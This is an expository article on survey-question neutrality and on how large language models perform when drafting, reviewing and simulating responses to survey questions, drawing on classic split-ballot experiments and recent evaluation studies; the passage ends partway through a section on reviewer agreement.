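# Language models as writers of survey questions and as simulated respondents

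## What makes a survey question neutral, and what language models are asked to do

A survey measures what a group of people do, know or think by putting the same questions to a sample of them. The answers depend partly on the people and partly on the questions. A neutral question is one whose wording, answer options and placement do not push respondents towards one answer, and survey researchers have spent most of a century learning how hard such questions are to write. In the past few years they have begun to use large language models, which are programs trained on large collections of text to continue a passage. A model can draft a questionnaire, criticise one, or fill one in as a person of a given age and party might. Judging how well it does these tasks requires some understanding of how researchers recognise a question that isn't neutral, and nearly all of that knowledge comes from experiments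 on people.

### Experiments on people

Answers to questions of fact can, in principle, be checked against outside records. Researchers have compared the share of respondents who claim to have voted with the official returns, and found that more people claim to vote than do. This is an example of social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that looks good to others. Opinions cannot be checked this way, so research on opinion questions relies mainly on the split-ballot experiment, as Kalton and Schuman (1982) explain in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, a review of the experimental literature. The researcher divides a sample at random and gives each half a different version of a question. Since the halves are alike apart from chance, a difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the version. This method can show that wording changes the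 answers, but it usually cannot show which wording is better.

A wording effect is a change in answers caused by a change of words that should not matter to the opinion. The best-known example dates from 1941, when the opinion researcher Donald Rugg compared a question on whether the United States should *allow* public speeches against democracy with one on whether it should *forbid* them. According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, a textbook account of the study, far more people said no to "allow" than said yes to "forbid", even though not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it.

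Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" changes what respondents consider by making the threat to civil liberties easier to see, and fewer people want to support that threat. Based on later experiments, *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* (Holleman, 2006) instead suggests that the verb changes only how people translate a given attitude into an answer, because people with similar attitudes are readier to say "no, not forbid" than "yes, allow". A pollster who asked only one version of the question could not detect either effect.

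Many questionnaires measure attitudes by asking respondents whether they agree or disagree with a statement. This can distort the results because people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a tendency usually called acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose experiments supply much of this literature, tested two opposite statements. Statement A held that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and statement B reversed the blame. Anyone who agrees with A should disagree with B, but Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6% agreed with A and only 43.2% disagreed with B. Analysts often distrust the overall percentages and compare groups instead, assuming that a flaw in the question shifts every group equally. That assumption failed in this experiment, where changing the statement also changed the relation between answers and education.

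The order of the answer options matters too. In 1984 the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, tested the option-position effect, a change in how often people choose an answer caused by its place in the list. Interviewers showed respondents a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked which three were the most desirable. About two-thirds of the sample saw the standard order and the rest saw it reversed. When good manners came first, 26.4% of respondents chose it, compared with 10.1% when it came last. Being a good student rose from 6.5% in last place to 16.4% in first. Honesty, the most popular choice in both orders, fell 17 percentage points when it moved from third place to eleventh. Sound judgement was near the middle of both cards and hardly changed. Assignment to the two cards was not purely random, since the people who saw the standard order were better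 educated, but this probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

An advantage for early options is called primacy. A common explanation is that people think harder about the first items they read, and that many save effort by stopping at the first acceptable answer, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The 1984 results fit this explanation because the effect was stronger among respondents with less education and smaller vocabularies. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, people think most about the last one, so the same reasoning predicts recency, an advantage for options at the end of the list. The evidence for recency is more mixed. Kalton and Schuman cite some experiments in which the last option gained, several with a negligible effect, and a set of four simple questions in which the first option gained about 2%, on the border of statistical significance.

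A question can also change the answers to the one after it, which is a question-order effect. In September 1997 the polling organisation Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore, then president and vice-president, were honest and trustworthy. Half the sample heard about Clinton first and half about Gore. The figures appear in Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (the QQ equality is a statistical regularity in order effects of this kind):

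| | Rated honest when asked about first | Rated honest when asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

The gap between the two men was 18 points when each man's name came first and 3 points when it came second, because each man's rating moved towards the other's. Question order does not always draw answers together. In an experiment on driving standards that Kalton and Schuman describe, the share of respondents who said standards in general were lower than they used to be was 34% when that question came first and 27% when it followed a question about young drivers. Perhaps some respondents who had just answered about young drivers took "in general" to mean all other drivers. Order can also affect factual reports. People reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes when interviewers for the American National Crime Survey asked a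 series of attitude questions about crime before the questions on victimisation.

These examples are famous partly because they are large. Researchers have often changed the order of closely related questions and found no difference, and Kalton and Schuman concede that the field largely did not know when effects would appear. Because people do not show every effect on every question, a language model that reacts to a change of wording is behaving like a person only if people react to the same change, on the same question, in the same direction.

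### The usual design rules

Questionnaire designers follow a few rules based on such results or on logic. One rule based on logic is that each question should cover only one topic. A double-barrelled question covers two topics but allows one answer. A respondent who wants more money for schools and less for roads has no way to answer "Should the government spend more on schools and roads?", and nobody can tell what a "yes" referred to.

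Balanced wording gives the opposing view a fair mention. Its opposite is the leading question, whose wording suggests the expected answer. The simplest way to add balance is to replace "Do you favour X?" with "Do you favour or oppose X?", and Kalton and Schuman found that this generally makes only a small difference to the answers. Spelling out a real alternative ("Do you favour X or Y?") often makes a large difference. For the crime statements above, a balanced version would ask respondents to choose between individuals and social conditions as the main cause, so there is no statement to agree with. But a spelled-out alternative can bring in considerations that the shorter question didn't raise, in which case the two versions no longer measure quite the same opinion.

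The answer options should cover what people want to say, which is hard to achieve. Schuman and Presser asked people what they most prefer in a job, giving some a list of five answers and letting others answer in their own words. Of those given the list, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Of those answering in their own words, 21.3% said something comparable, and nearly 60% of all the free answers fit none of the five options. They then rebuilt the list from the free answers, but the new options still covered only 58% of free answers.

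A complete set of answer options also includes "no opinion" and a middle position. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30% of respondents gave an opinion, but 10% or less did when "no opinion" was an explicit option. Offering a middle position raised the share of respondents choosing it by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another.

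Options that form a scale, such as "excellent" to "poor", should run in their natural order, and a careful designer reverses the scale for half the sample. Options with no natural order can appear in a random order for each respondent, and so can questions that might influence one another. Order can affect answers even to a question about money. In a telephone experiment, interviewers asked whether family income was above a series of thresholds. When they started at $5,000 and worked up, 37.5% of respondents reported $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% when they started at $25,000 and worked down.

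Finally, the question should not imply that one answer is right or respectable. For sensitive subjects, designers sometimes present the embarrassing answer as common or acceptable so that respondents feel free to give it. This may well make answers more accurate, but it deliberately encourages one answer to offset the pressure against giving it.

The other rules have similar limits. Randomising the order of a list spreads the advantage of the top place over all the options, but each respondent still sees one option at the top. If the General Social Survey had given its two cards to equal halves of the sample and pooled the results, the figure for good manners would have been about 18%. Neither card produced that figure, and there is no special reason to treat it as what Americans really think. A designer must also either offer a middle option or leave it out, and the choice affects the answers.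 No outside record of opinions can show which version is correct, so the rules can remove known distortions but cannot produce an absolutely neutral wording. Kalton and Schuman recommend measuring any important concept with several questions that differ in form, wording and context.

Designers also pretest draft questions before fielding a survey. They may run a small pilot, ask experts to review the draft, or hold cognitive interviews, in which a test respondent explains how they understood a question and arrived at an answer. These checks catch problems that rules about balance would miss. In one British study of questions about television, researchers asked people what proportion of their evening viewing they spent on news programmes. Very few of the 246 respondents knew what "proportion" meant, and only one of them knew how to work it out.

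### Drafting, reviewing and answering

Language models are now used at several of these points. *Employing large language models in survey research* (Jansen, Jung and Salminen, 2023), an early discussion paper with no experiments, suggested that models could phrase questions, pinpoint inconsistencies, propose answer options and simulate human responses. That list mixes three quite different jobs, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

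A model that *drafts* questions takes a topic, and perhaps a target population, and writes survey questions. People can then rate the questions, or put them to respondents and examine the data. A model that *reviews* questions takes a draft and lists its faults, ideally with fixes. A natural way to evaluate it is to count how many real faults it finds and how many it wrongly reports. Both tasks use knowledge that textbooks state explicitly, so a model could learn from them that "Don't you agree that..." is a leading opening, just as it learns other facts.

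A language model can also *answer* survey questions. The researcher gives it a persona prompt, which describes a person and may include their age, party or earlier answers, followed by the survey question. A model used this way is called a simulated respondent, and a set of simulated respondents is often called a silicon sample. Its task is to answer the question rather than judge the wording, and a split-ballot experiment can measure whether the wording affects its answers. A model might therefore explain acquiescence correctly when reviewing a questionnaire and still agree with both of Schuman and Presser's crime statements when answering one. Researchers can also combine the two uses by testing a draft questionnaire on simulated respondents before paying for real ones.

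The fullest map of where researchers use the models comes from Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *More Parameters Than Populations*, a systematic review still in progress at publication. They searched three sources with 10 keywords for language models and 62 for surveys, which yielded 1,766 candidate publications. After removing duplicates and screening the rest they kept 161, and citation links added 28 more, for a total of 189 papers from January 2019 to January 2025. They sorted these by whether the model comes in before, during or after data collection. The empirical applications are concentrated in three areas:

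- instrument development, which includes writing and pretesting questions;
- the modelling of synthetic respondents;
- the automatic classification of text, such as sorting open-ended answers into categories.

Drafting and reviewing questions belong to the first of these areas and answering them to the second, so the tasks described above fall in areas where much of the activity is. Classification is a separate task, done after the questions have already influenced the answers. Buskirk and colleagues found much less work on live interviewing, recruitment and adapting questionnaires across languages. They also found few papers that tested a model systematically across several populations, languages or survey topics, so the only available result may be one for American political questions in English.

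The review is a limited guide to this subject. One author did the classification, and a second round of coding was still to come. The review's definition of "language model" includes everything since BERT, a 2018 system that analysed text but could not hold a conversation or play a respondent. Its criteria excluded experiments on the models themselves and papers that use survey data to judge a model's quality. Much of the evidence on whether models react to wording comes from such studies. The review describes how survey researchers used models up to the start of 2025, but does not establish how far the models can be trusted with that work.

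### From a model to a response distribution

A survey result is a response distribution, the share of answers each option receives. A human sample produces one because many people each answer once. With a model, the researcher has to construct the distribution, usually in one of two ways.

One way to estimate a model's distribution of answers is sampling, in which the researcher sends the same prompt many times, lets the model write an answer each time, and counts the answers. The answers can vary because the model generates text by drawing at random from likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At a low temperature the model nearly always takes the most likely continuation, and at a higher one it takes less likely ones more often. The distribution therefore depends partly on the temperature the researcher chooses. It also has sampling error, as a poll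 does. If the true share of an answer is *p* and there are *n* independent draws, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 5 percentage points for an even split and 100 draws. Researchers can also write many persona prompts and draw one answer from each, which looks more like a survey of different people.

The other way is to read the probabilities directly. A model produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and before each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The researcher labels the options A and B, ends the prompt where the answer should come, and looks up the probabilities of those two letters. Suppose they are 0.54 and 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, such as the first word of a refusal. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives 60% for A and 40% for B. This method takes a single pass through the model and has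 no sampling error, but it works only with models that expose their probabilities.

Researchers can use either kind of distribution in a split-ballot comparison. With a model, they can also ask the same persona both the "allow" and the "forbid" question in separate conversations, so that neither answer influences the other. If they asked one person both questions, answering the first could affect the answer to the second.

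If a persona gives A a probability of 0.6, that does not necessarily mean that 60% of the people who fit the description would choose A. Kang calls using token probabilities in place of a response distribution a measurement assumption, and lists ways it can fail. Earlier work had found that the probabilities of the first token sometimes do not match the answer the model then writes. Models can also show a label effect, favoring an option's letter or number regardless of the option's content. Researchers guard against this by running each question twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

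Kang's own pilot showed a more basic failure in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small, openly available model trained to follow instructions. Nearly all the probability was on one answer for 17 of 18 pairs of questions put to the model directly, and for 7 of 8 put to it as a survey respondent. Spot checks with sampled answers agreed with these probabilities, so sampling would not have helped. Larger models may behave differently, and a silicon sample can still show a spread of opinion if the model strongly favors different answers for different personas. But a single prompt like these produces hardly any distribution to compare with a human one, and a change of wording may have no visible effect until it is strong enough to flip the answer. Kang advises checking for adequate spread, and swapping the labels, before interpreting anything else.

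## Evaluations of the questions that models write

Writing questions was one of the first survey tasks that companies gave to language models. *Application and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023), a conference abstract, describes a feature that SurveyMonkey had recently introduced to help customers design surveys. Judging such questions is harder than producing them. Researchers have asked people to rate the questions, used software to predict how well they will measure an opinion, and varied the prompt to see which faults appear or disappear. None of these methods directly measures whether a question pushes respondents towards an answer.

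### Ratings by readers

The most detailed rating study is *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, by Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025). They used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to draft a questionnaire and then revise it after a simulated pretest. Their first experiment was about political trust in the United States. They gave the model a theory of trust and asked it for statements that respondents would rate from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly".

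For the simulated pretest, the model wrote 50 descriptions of fictional Americans. One copy of the model acted as the interviewer, and other copies answered as these personas. After each answer, the interviewer asked a follow-up question of the kind used in cognitive interviews, such as what a term meant to the respondent. Another copy then read the transcripts with a list of possible faults, including double questions and leading phrases, and criticised and rewrote ten statements.

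The researchers recruited 238 Americans with degrees in politics, psychology, social work or sociology, and separately 13 experts from European research institutes. Both groups rated statements for several qualities on a scale of 1 to 5. Each quality had two items with opposite wording ("clear" and "ambiguous"), which limits the effect of the raters' own acquiescence. A second experiment, with 118 South Africans, compared an existing American climate survey with the model's adaptation of it.

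| Raters | Quality | Before revision | After revision | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 238 Americans | Clarity | 3.16 | 2.86 | −0.27 |
| | Specificity | 2.86 | 3.00 | +0.17 |
| | Bias | 3.50 | 3.48 | −0.02 |
| 13 experts | Clarity | 3.61 | 2.95 | −0.54 |
| | Specificity | 2.98 | 2.72 | −0.26 |
| | Bias | 2.83 | 3.13 | +0.25 |
| 118 South Africans | Clarity | 3.87 | 3.97 | +0.09 |
| | Specificity | 3.77 | 3.72 | −0.06 |
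| | Bias | 2.58 | 2.51 | −0.07 |

A higher bias score means that raters thought the text was more biased. The effect size is the difference between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation of the ratings. The paper does not report it, but it can be calculated from the published means and standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

Both groups found the trust statements less clear after the revisions from the simulated pretest, and the experts also found them more biased. The Americans found the revised statements slightly more specific, while the experts found them slightly less so. All of these differences were statistically significant, but Adhikari and colleagues warn that a panel of 13 is small and that a larger one might give a different result.

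The rewritten statements suggest that the experts' criticism was reasonable. The draft said that Congress shows integrity in its decisions and actions. The revision said that it "consistently upholds ethical standards and transparency", which combines two claims. Another draft statement said that the government's policies were effectively addressing the nation's key problems. The revision read "Some government policies effectively address economic, healthcare, and educational challenges". This covers three areas but allows only one answer. The word "some" also makes the statement much easier to accept, since even a critic of the government can probably think of a policy that works. One expert remarked that their answers to some questions would change from "yes" to "no" after revision. The model had therefore changed what some statements measured. It had also written double-barrelled statements,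 although its prompt listed double questions first among the faults.

Adhikari and colleagues infer from these ratings that language models already write good questions and that further pretesting might be unnecessary. The experiment doesn't support this. It compared GPT-4o's drafts with GPT-4o's revisions of them, so it shows that this simulated pretest did more harm than good. It included no pretest on real people and no statements written by a person. The drafts could be mediocre and still be better than the revisions, and the Americans rated the drafts' clarity at 3.16 on average, barely above the midpoint of the scale.

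The reviewing step was also weak evidence about the drafts. The paper notes that models tend to keep suggesting changes for as long as someone asks, so a criticised statement was not necessarily faulty. A clean report would not have been reassuring either, because the model's own revisions contained faults on its list. The human raters were nearly all graduates with some experience of surveys, so they were unlikely to reveal the sort of trouble that the British television researchers found with the word "proportion". The paper concludes that human oversight is still necessary, which is more cautious than its suggestion about pretesting.

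The bias ratings are hard to interpret. The Americans rated the drafts 3.50, on the biased side of the scale, but a statement offered for agreement has to take a side. Some participants also seem to have judged the politics rather than the wording. One explained a choice between two versions by saying that the government clearly does not keep all its promises. Someone who distrusts Congress may well call a statement that praises it biased.

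The drafts have a fault that the ratings could not isolate. All ten statements that the model rewrote are favourable to Congress, the government or politicians, so people who tend to agree with any statement will appear trusting. A designer would normally include some unfavourable statements, but the model does not mention this in any of its reasons for the revisions.

The South African experiment started from better questions, a standard set of 30 about global warming. The researchers replaced "United States" with "South Africa" and ran the same kind of simulated pretest with South African personas. The model proposed changes to only five questions. Raters found the new versions slightly clearer and slightly less biased, but both effects were under a tenth of a standard deviation and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. When participants saw the two versions side by side,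 they preferred the new one for four of the five questions.

Some of these changes made the questions less neutral or altered their subject. One original question asked how much respondents "support or oppose" tax rebates for energy-efficient vehicles and solar panels. The adapted version asked how much they would "support" financial incentives, with "oppose" only in the answer options. Another original question asked how often people discuss global warming with friends and family, and the adaptation asked about "in-depth" discussions, which are presumably rarer. Since participants rejected only one adapted question, they must have preferred at least one of these two adaptations to the original. The model was right to change a question about "Congress", which made little sense in South Africa, but it substituted "your national legislative bodies" where a local designer would probably have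 written "Parliament".

### Predicted measurement quality

Raters may miss faults that show up only in the data. The Survey Quality Predictor, a free online tool, uses a question's features to estimate how good the resulting data would be. *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions* (Felderer, Repke and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, SQP 3.0.

The tool learned from experiments in which people answered questions about several related opinions, each in more than one format. Comparing the answers lets analysts split a response *Y* into three parts:

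*Y* = *F* + *M* + *e*

Here *F* is the opinion, *M* is the effect of the format or method (some people always avoid the ends of a scale, for example), and *e* is random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that remains after removing random error. Validity, in the narrow sense used here, is the share of that remaining variance which comes from the opinion rather than the method. Multiplying the two gives the quality of the question:

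quality = Var(*F* + *M*)/Var(*Y*) × Var(*F*)/Var(*F* + *M*) = Var(*F*)/Var(*Y*)

A quality of 0.6 means that 60% of the variation in answers reflects differences in opinion. Felderer and colleagues had quality estimates for 6,218 questions, most of them from the European Social Survey, and trained a statistical model to predict reliability and validity from 55 coded characteristics of each question, including the topic, the number of answer options, the order of their labels, the number of words and syllables, and whether the question has an introduction. The typical prediction error was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was larger for very poor questions, whose quality the model tends to overestimate.

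The tool barely measures neutrality. One characteristic, balance, records whether the question mentions both sides of the issue, so it would detect the missing "oppose" in the tax rebate question. But balance isn't among the 15 strongest predictors of reliability or validity. The tool also doesn't account for what words mean. A question about "public spending" and one about "reckless spending" have the same number of words and syllables, and would probably get the same score.

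A more basic limit is that the formula cannot detect a bias that shifts every answer equally. If a leading phrase raises every respondent's answer by one point, the average changes but the variances do not, so the quality score stays the same. The published percentages will be wrong, and even a perfect estimate of quality would not show it. A slanted question can lower measured quality if it moves some people's answers more than others'.

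Fuchs, Haensch and Weber (2026), in *AI for Survey Design*, used the tool to score model-written questions. They asked five models for questions on 15 concepts in each of four domains (work, living conditions, national politics and recent politics), using three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt gives only the task, a role prompt tells the model which kind of expert to act as, and a chain-of-thought prompt asks it to reason in steps before answering. This produced 900 questions, of which 612 were valid. A procedure assisted by a language model then coded the question characteristics that the predictor needs.

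The results by model were:

- GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o-mini and the large LLaMA 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, reached similar quality.
- The GPT-4o models were more consistent than the LLaMA models. The features of LLaMA's questions changed with the size of the model and with the prompt.
- The small LLaMA 3.1 8B and GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, failed to produce valid results.

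Chain-of-thought prompts gave the highest quality overall. *LLMs generate survey questions with quality comparable to those used in practice*, a poster on the same study, makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, that prompting matters more than the model or its size. For comparison, the poster gives an average quality of 0.58 for questions in the predictor's database and a usual range of 0.2 to 0.7.

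The prompt's most visible effect was on how many questions had an introductory text, which was 90% with chain-of-thought prompts, 33% with role prompts and 12% with zero-shot prompts. This can hardly explain the better scores, because Felderer and colleagues found that features of the introduction were among the least important predictors. The two most important were the topic and the type of concept. The researcher chooses both before the model writes the question, so part of the question's predicted quality comes from the request. The comparison with questions used in practice also excludes the nearly one-third of the model output that was not valid.

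The tool gives reasonable evidence that the better models can write technically well-formed questions, but much less evidence about whether those questions are slanted. The study is from 2026, but most of the models it tested date from 2024, so current models may well produce fewer invalid questions.

### What the prompt changes

*The Task Is to Improve the Ask*, a 2024 conference paper by Trent Buskirk, Adam Eck and Jerry Timbrook, tests which words in a prompt affect the quality of the questions that ChatGPT writes. *They May Be Large, But Should They Be In Charge?* (Buskirk, 2025) describes three experiments. The first varied whether the prompt contained the word "survey" and whether it asked for "response options", "answer choices" or neither. The second varied whether the prompt asked for clarifications and remarks in parentheses, and the third tried to control the reading level.

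Buskirk reports that the first experiment used two rules from a standard textbook, and that ChatGPT often broke the rule that a question should apply to the respondent. Asked for a question about how adults get their health insurance, it wrote one about the options available to adults in general, which respondents could answer only if they knew the insurance market. Asked about people's earnings, it wrote a question on the median income of American adults in 2021. "Response options" and "answer choices" mean practically the same thing to a survey researcher, but the share of questions about the respondent's own situation differed significantly between prompts with the first phrase and prompts with the second or neither (χ² = 81.61 with 2 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001).

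*Prompted for a Discussion About Prompt Engineering* (Buskirk, 2025) reports a related analysis. Some prompts produced questions that read more like a quiz or an essay assignment, while others produced questions more like open-ended survey questions. The difference was again highly significant. A likely reason is that much of the text from which models learn what a question looks like comes from exams and reference pages. When a prompt doesn't make the purpose clear, the model has to infer it.

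The other rule was to ask one question at a time. Here, the effect of asking for answer options depended on whether the prompt also contained the word "survey". Together, these two parts of the prompt explained about 36% of the variation in whether ChatGPT asked a single question, and differences between topics explained about 30%. In one failure, ChatGPT asked whether respondents had changed their drug use during the COVID-19 pandemic, then asked them to describe the changes and the factors behind them. A designer would split this into at least two questions.

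These experiments show that explicit instructions change the structure of the output, but that small changes in an instruction affect it more than they should. Reading level poses a further difficulty, because a model may be unable to check whether it has followed the instruction. Buskirk reports work with Kristen Olson in which several chatbots tried to compute readability statistics for survey questions. The chatbots gave correct formulas but often miscounted the inputs, such as words of several syllables, or counted the wrong things. A researcher who wants a question at an eighth-grade level should check it with an ordinary readability program.

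There is little evidence on newer models. *AI Can Help with Survey Writing*, an unsigned online article from April 2026, describes one reviewer's test of ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which is now its maker's latest model. The prompt asked for a survey about online medical care and told the models to follow best practice in survey design. The reviewer found that models could write clear, neutral questions and avoid some double-barrelled wording. The answer options had more faults than the question wording. One rating scale ran from "Very poor" to "Excellent", which are not equally strong, and some lists lacked a needed "Other" option. The test relied on one prompt and one person's judgment, so it can't show how common these faults are, but it suggests that checking only the question wording would miss many of them.

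### Clear questions and neutral questions

Clarity and neutrality are different properties. "Don't you agree that the government wastes too much of your money?" is short and easy to understand, but it is a leading question. Hardly anyone understood the question about the "proportion" of viewing time spent on news, although it did not favor any answer. A model trained to write fluent, simple text could therefore earn high ratings for clarity without having learned much about neutrality.

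Asking readers to rate a question's bias detects only the bias they can see. Neither the "allow" nor the "forbid" version of Rugg's question looks particularly biased, yet the two got very different answers. Even an expert cannot reliably tell from reading a new question how much its wording will affect the answers.

The direct test would be a split-ballot experiment that compares a model-written version of a question with an expert-written one, but no such experiment appears to have been published. The closest study is *From Prompt to Practice*, in which 140 American undergraduates completed both established psychological scales (sets of items whose answers are combined into one score) and scales written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote a self-esteem scale and a right-wing authoritarianism scale, each from a one-line prompt, and nobody edited the items.

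The model's scales performed well by conventional standards. Scores on the two self-esteem scales correlated strongly, as did overall scores on the two authoritarianism scales. The model's self-esteem items were also more consistent with one another than those of the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, the established measure, though that isn't necessarily an advantage. Half of Rosenberg's items are negatively worded, so respondents who agree with everything contradict themselves and lower the scale's consistency. If most of the model's items were worded in the same direction, such respondents would raise the items' consistency.

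A strong correlation means that the two scales put people in roughly the same order, but one could still give everyone a higher score. The study also found no difference in average self-esteem between the scales, but it compared them after standardising the scores. Standardising usually sets each scale's average to zero, which would have made any difference impossible to detect. Every student also completed both scales, so answering one may have influenced their answers to the other. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) likewise compares validated psychological instruments with generated ones, using measures of how much information the items capture about respondents. These measures again assess how well items tell people apart, not whether they push everyone's answers in the same direction.

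A model may also reproduce wording that experts have already tested. *From Prompt to Practice* classed 2 of the 25 generated items as close paraphrases of items in the scales they were compared with. The first authoritarianism item was almost word for word the same as an item in two other published scales. Good results on such well-studied subjects may not carry over to a new policy or product, for which the model has no established questions to draw on.

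A split-ballot experiment would show whether replacing the expert's question with the model's changes the survey's result, but usually not which result was right. Two experts would also word a question differently and might get different answers, so a good design would include a second expert's version. Researchers could then compare the difference between the model's and an expert's results with the difference between the two experts' results.

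Comparing two versions of a question would need a fairly large sample. If opinion on the question is evenly divided, a study needs about 1,570 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual significance level. The 238 Americans in the political trust study, divided into two groups, would have been enough to detect a difference of about 18 points.

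## Tests of models as reviewers of flawed questions

A split-ballot experiment exposes a bad question only after the researcher has paid for the fieldwork. Designers therefore try to catch faults earlier by reading the draft critically, and a language model can do this in seconds because it needs only the text. A reviewer can miss a real fault or report one in a sound question. Its hit rate is the share of real faults it finds, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound questions it flags.

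A reviewer's hit rate means little without its false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that criticised every question would never miss a faulty one. Suppose that 20 of 100 draft questions are faulty. A reviewer with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 15 faulty questions and 8 sound ones. A reviewer with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 50% flags three more faulty questions but also 40 sound ones, so more than two-thirds of its warnings are wrong.

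To calculate these rates, researchers need to know which questions are faulty. They can plant the faults themselves or use an expert's verdicts on the same questions as the answer key. Planting faults makes the key more reliable, but the test then covers only faults the researchers thought of. An expert can review real drafts, but another expert might disagree with the verdicts.

### Planted flaws

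Sturgis, Roberts and Robinson (2026), in *LLMs for survey pretesting*, gave models 20 questions with deliberate faults and, as controls, 7 questions from the European Social Survey, a large academic survey. They tried a simple expert review, in which the model criticises the question directly, and three versions of a prompt for simulated cognitive testing, which imitates a cognitive interview. Sturgis and Roberts describe a tool for simulated cognitive testing in DReMSS's webinar *Harnessing Generative AI for questionnaire design, evaluation and testing*. The tool uses set follow-up questions to examine how a respondent would understand the question, recall the relevant facts, form a judgement and choose an answer.

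A guided version of simulated cognitive testing performed best, finding 75% of the planted problems with few false alarms. Expert review and simulated cognitive testing found different types of problem, as they do when people carry them out, so Sturgis and colleagues suggest using both. Reviewing a 20-question survey took less than an hour and cost a few dollars.

This result is more encouraging for simulated pretesting than that of the political trust experiment, in which GPT-4o's revisions made the statements less clear. The two results are compatible because a model may find a fault and still write a bad replacement.

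Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, found more of the faults than the proprietary model in the test. But they were much worse at telling flawed questions from sound ones, and so behaved more like the suspicious reviewer in the example above. Structured prompts that worked well on the open-weight models worked poorly on the proprietary one, so a researcher who changes models should test the prompt again.

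The sample was small. If each question contained one fault, 75% means 15 out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89%. The 75% is also the best of several results on the same 20 questions, so part of its lead may be luck. The seven controls are an even weaker basis for estimating a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that flagged none of them could still have a true rate of up to about 35%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, since whoever plants a fault usually makes sure it is definitely there.

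### A checklist and an expert

Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026), in *Survey question evaluation at scale*, used 118 real draft questions that master's students on a questionnaire design course at the University of Lausanne had written in English for a paper questionnaire. Every reviewer applied the Question Appraisal System (QAS-99), a widely used checklist from the Research Triangle Institute in the United States. For each question, the checklist requires 27 yes/no decisions about how the question reads, its instructions, the clarity of the wording, its assumptions about the respondent, the demands on knowledge and memory, sensitivity, the answer options, and any other problems.

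Three sets of reviews covered all 118 questions. The 76 students had reviewed their own questions as coursework. One of the researchers, who has worked on questionnaire design for over 20 years, reviewed the full collection. The third set came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023 and which the researchers ran in September 2025. Their prompt explained the mental steps in answering a survey question and turned the checklist into direct questions, but gave no examples of faulty questions. They revised the prompt to make the model more critical.

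Even so, GPT-4 flagged an average of 3.5 problems per question, compared with 6.3 for the students and 12.1 for the expert. It needed less than a minute per question, while the expert reviews took about 15 minutes each.

Roberts and colleagues calculated the share of the expert's flags that GPT-4 and the students had each also raised. Averaged over the individual decisions, this hit rate was 22% for GPT-4 and 37% for the students. They also grouped the decisions by how a fault might damage the data. For faults that might make people skip the question, the hit rates were close, at 26% for GPT-4 and 29% for the students. For faults that risk measurement bias, the rates were 24% for GPT-4 and 51% for the students.

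"Measurement bias" is broader here than a lack of neutrality. The group contains five decisions: whether the question strains memory, whether it requires a calculation, whether its subject is sensitive, whether its wording is sensitive, and whether it implies a socially acceptable answer. Only the last two are mainly about how the wording might push respondents. The counts for individual faults are more informative than the averages:

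| Fault | Flagged by the expert | Also flagged by students | Also flagged by GPT-4 | Flagged by GPT-4 but not the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 110 | 66 | 53 | 3 |
| Inappropriate assumptions | 86 | 24 | 31 | 8 |
| Complex wording | 70 | 28 | 25 | 1 |
| Sensitive subject | 53 | 26 | 21 | 4 |
| Missing answer options | 88 | 21 | 13 | 1 |
| Sensitive wording | 38 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Double-barrelled question | 30 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
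| Socially acceptable answer implied | 70 | 33 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-4 did about as well as the students on complex wording and better on inappropriate assumptions. It also identified many of the sensitive subjects, but it almost never flagged that the wording itself might embarrass respondents or make one answer look respectable. The expert thought that 70 of the 118 questions implied a socially acceptable answer. GPT-4 flagged none of these and only one of the others, even though its checklist explicitly included this fault for every question.

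GPT-4 flagged only two questions as double-barrelled, while the expert flagged 30. This is odd, because double-barrelling is one of the best-known faults in survey design and is usually visible in the wording. The expert may have applied a broad definition, since the students found only 8 of the 30, but that would not explain why GPT-4 did so much worse than the students.

GPT-4 was also weak at finding problems with answer options in general. It found at least one in 28% of the questions, compared with 68% for the students and 94% for the expert. In the informal test of ChatGPT 5.4 and two Claude models, the answer options that the models wrote had more faults than their question wording. If newer models also overlook such faults when reviewing, asking a model to check its own questionnaire would leave many of these faults in place.

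### Agreement and its limits

Roberts and colleagues conclude that language models apply the checklist about as reliably as novices do. Part of their evidence is the share of decisions on which two reviewers agreed, whether both flagged a problem or neither did:

- GPT-4 and the students agreed on 74% of decisions.
- The students and the expert agreed on 64%.
- GPT-4 and the expert agreed on 63%.

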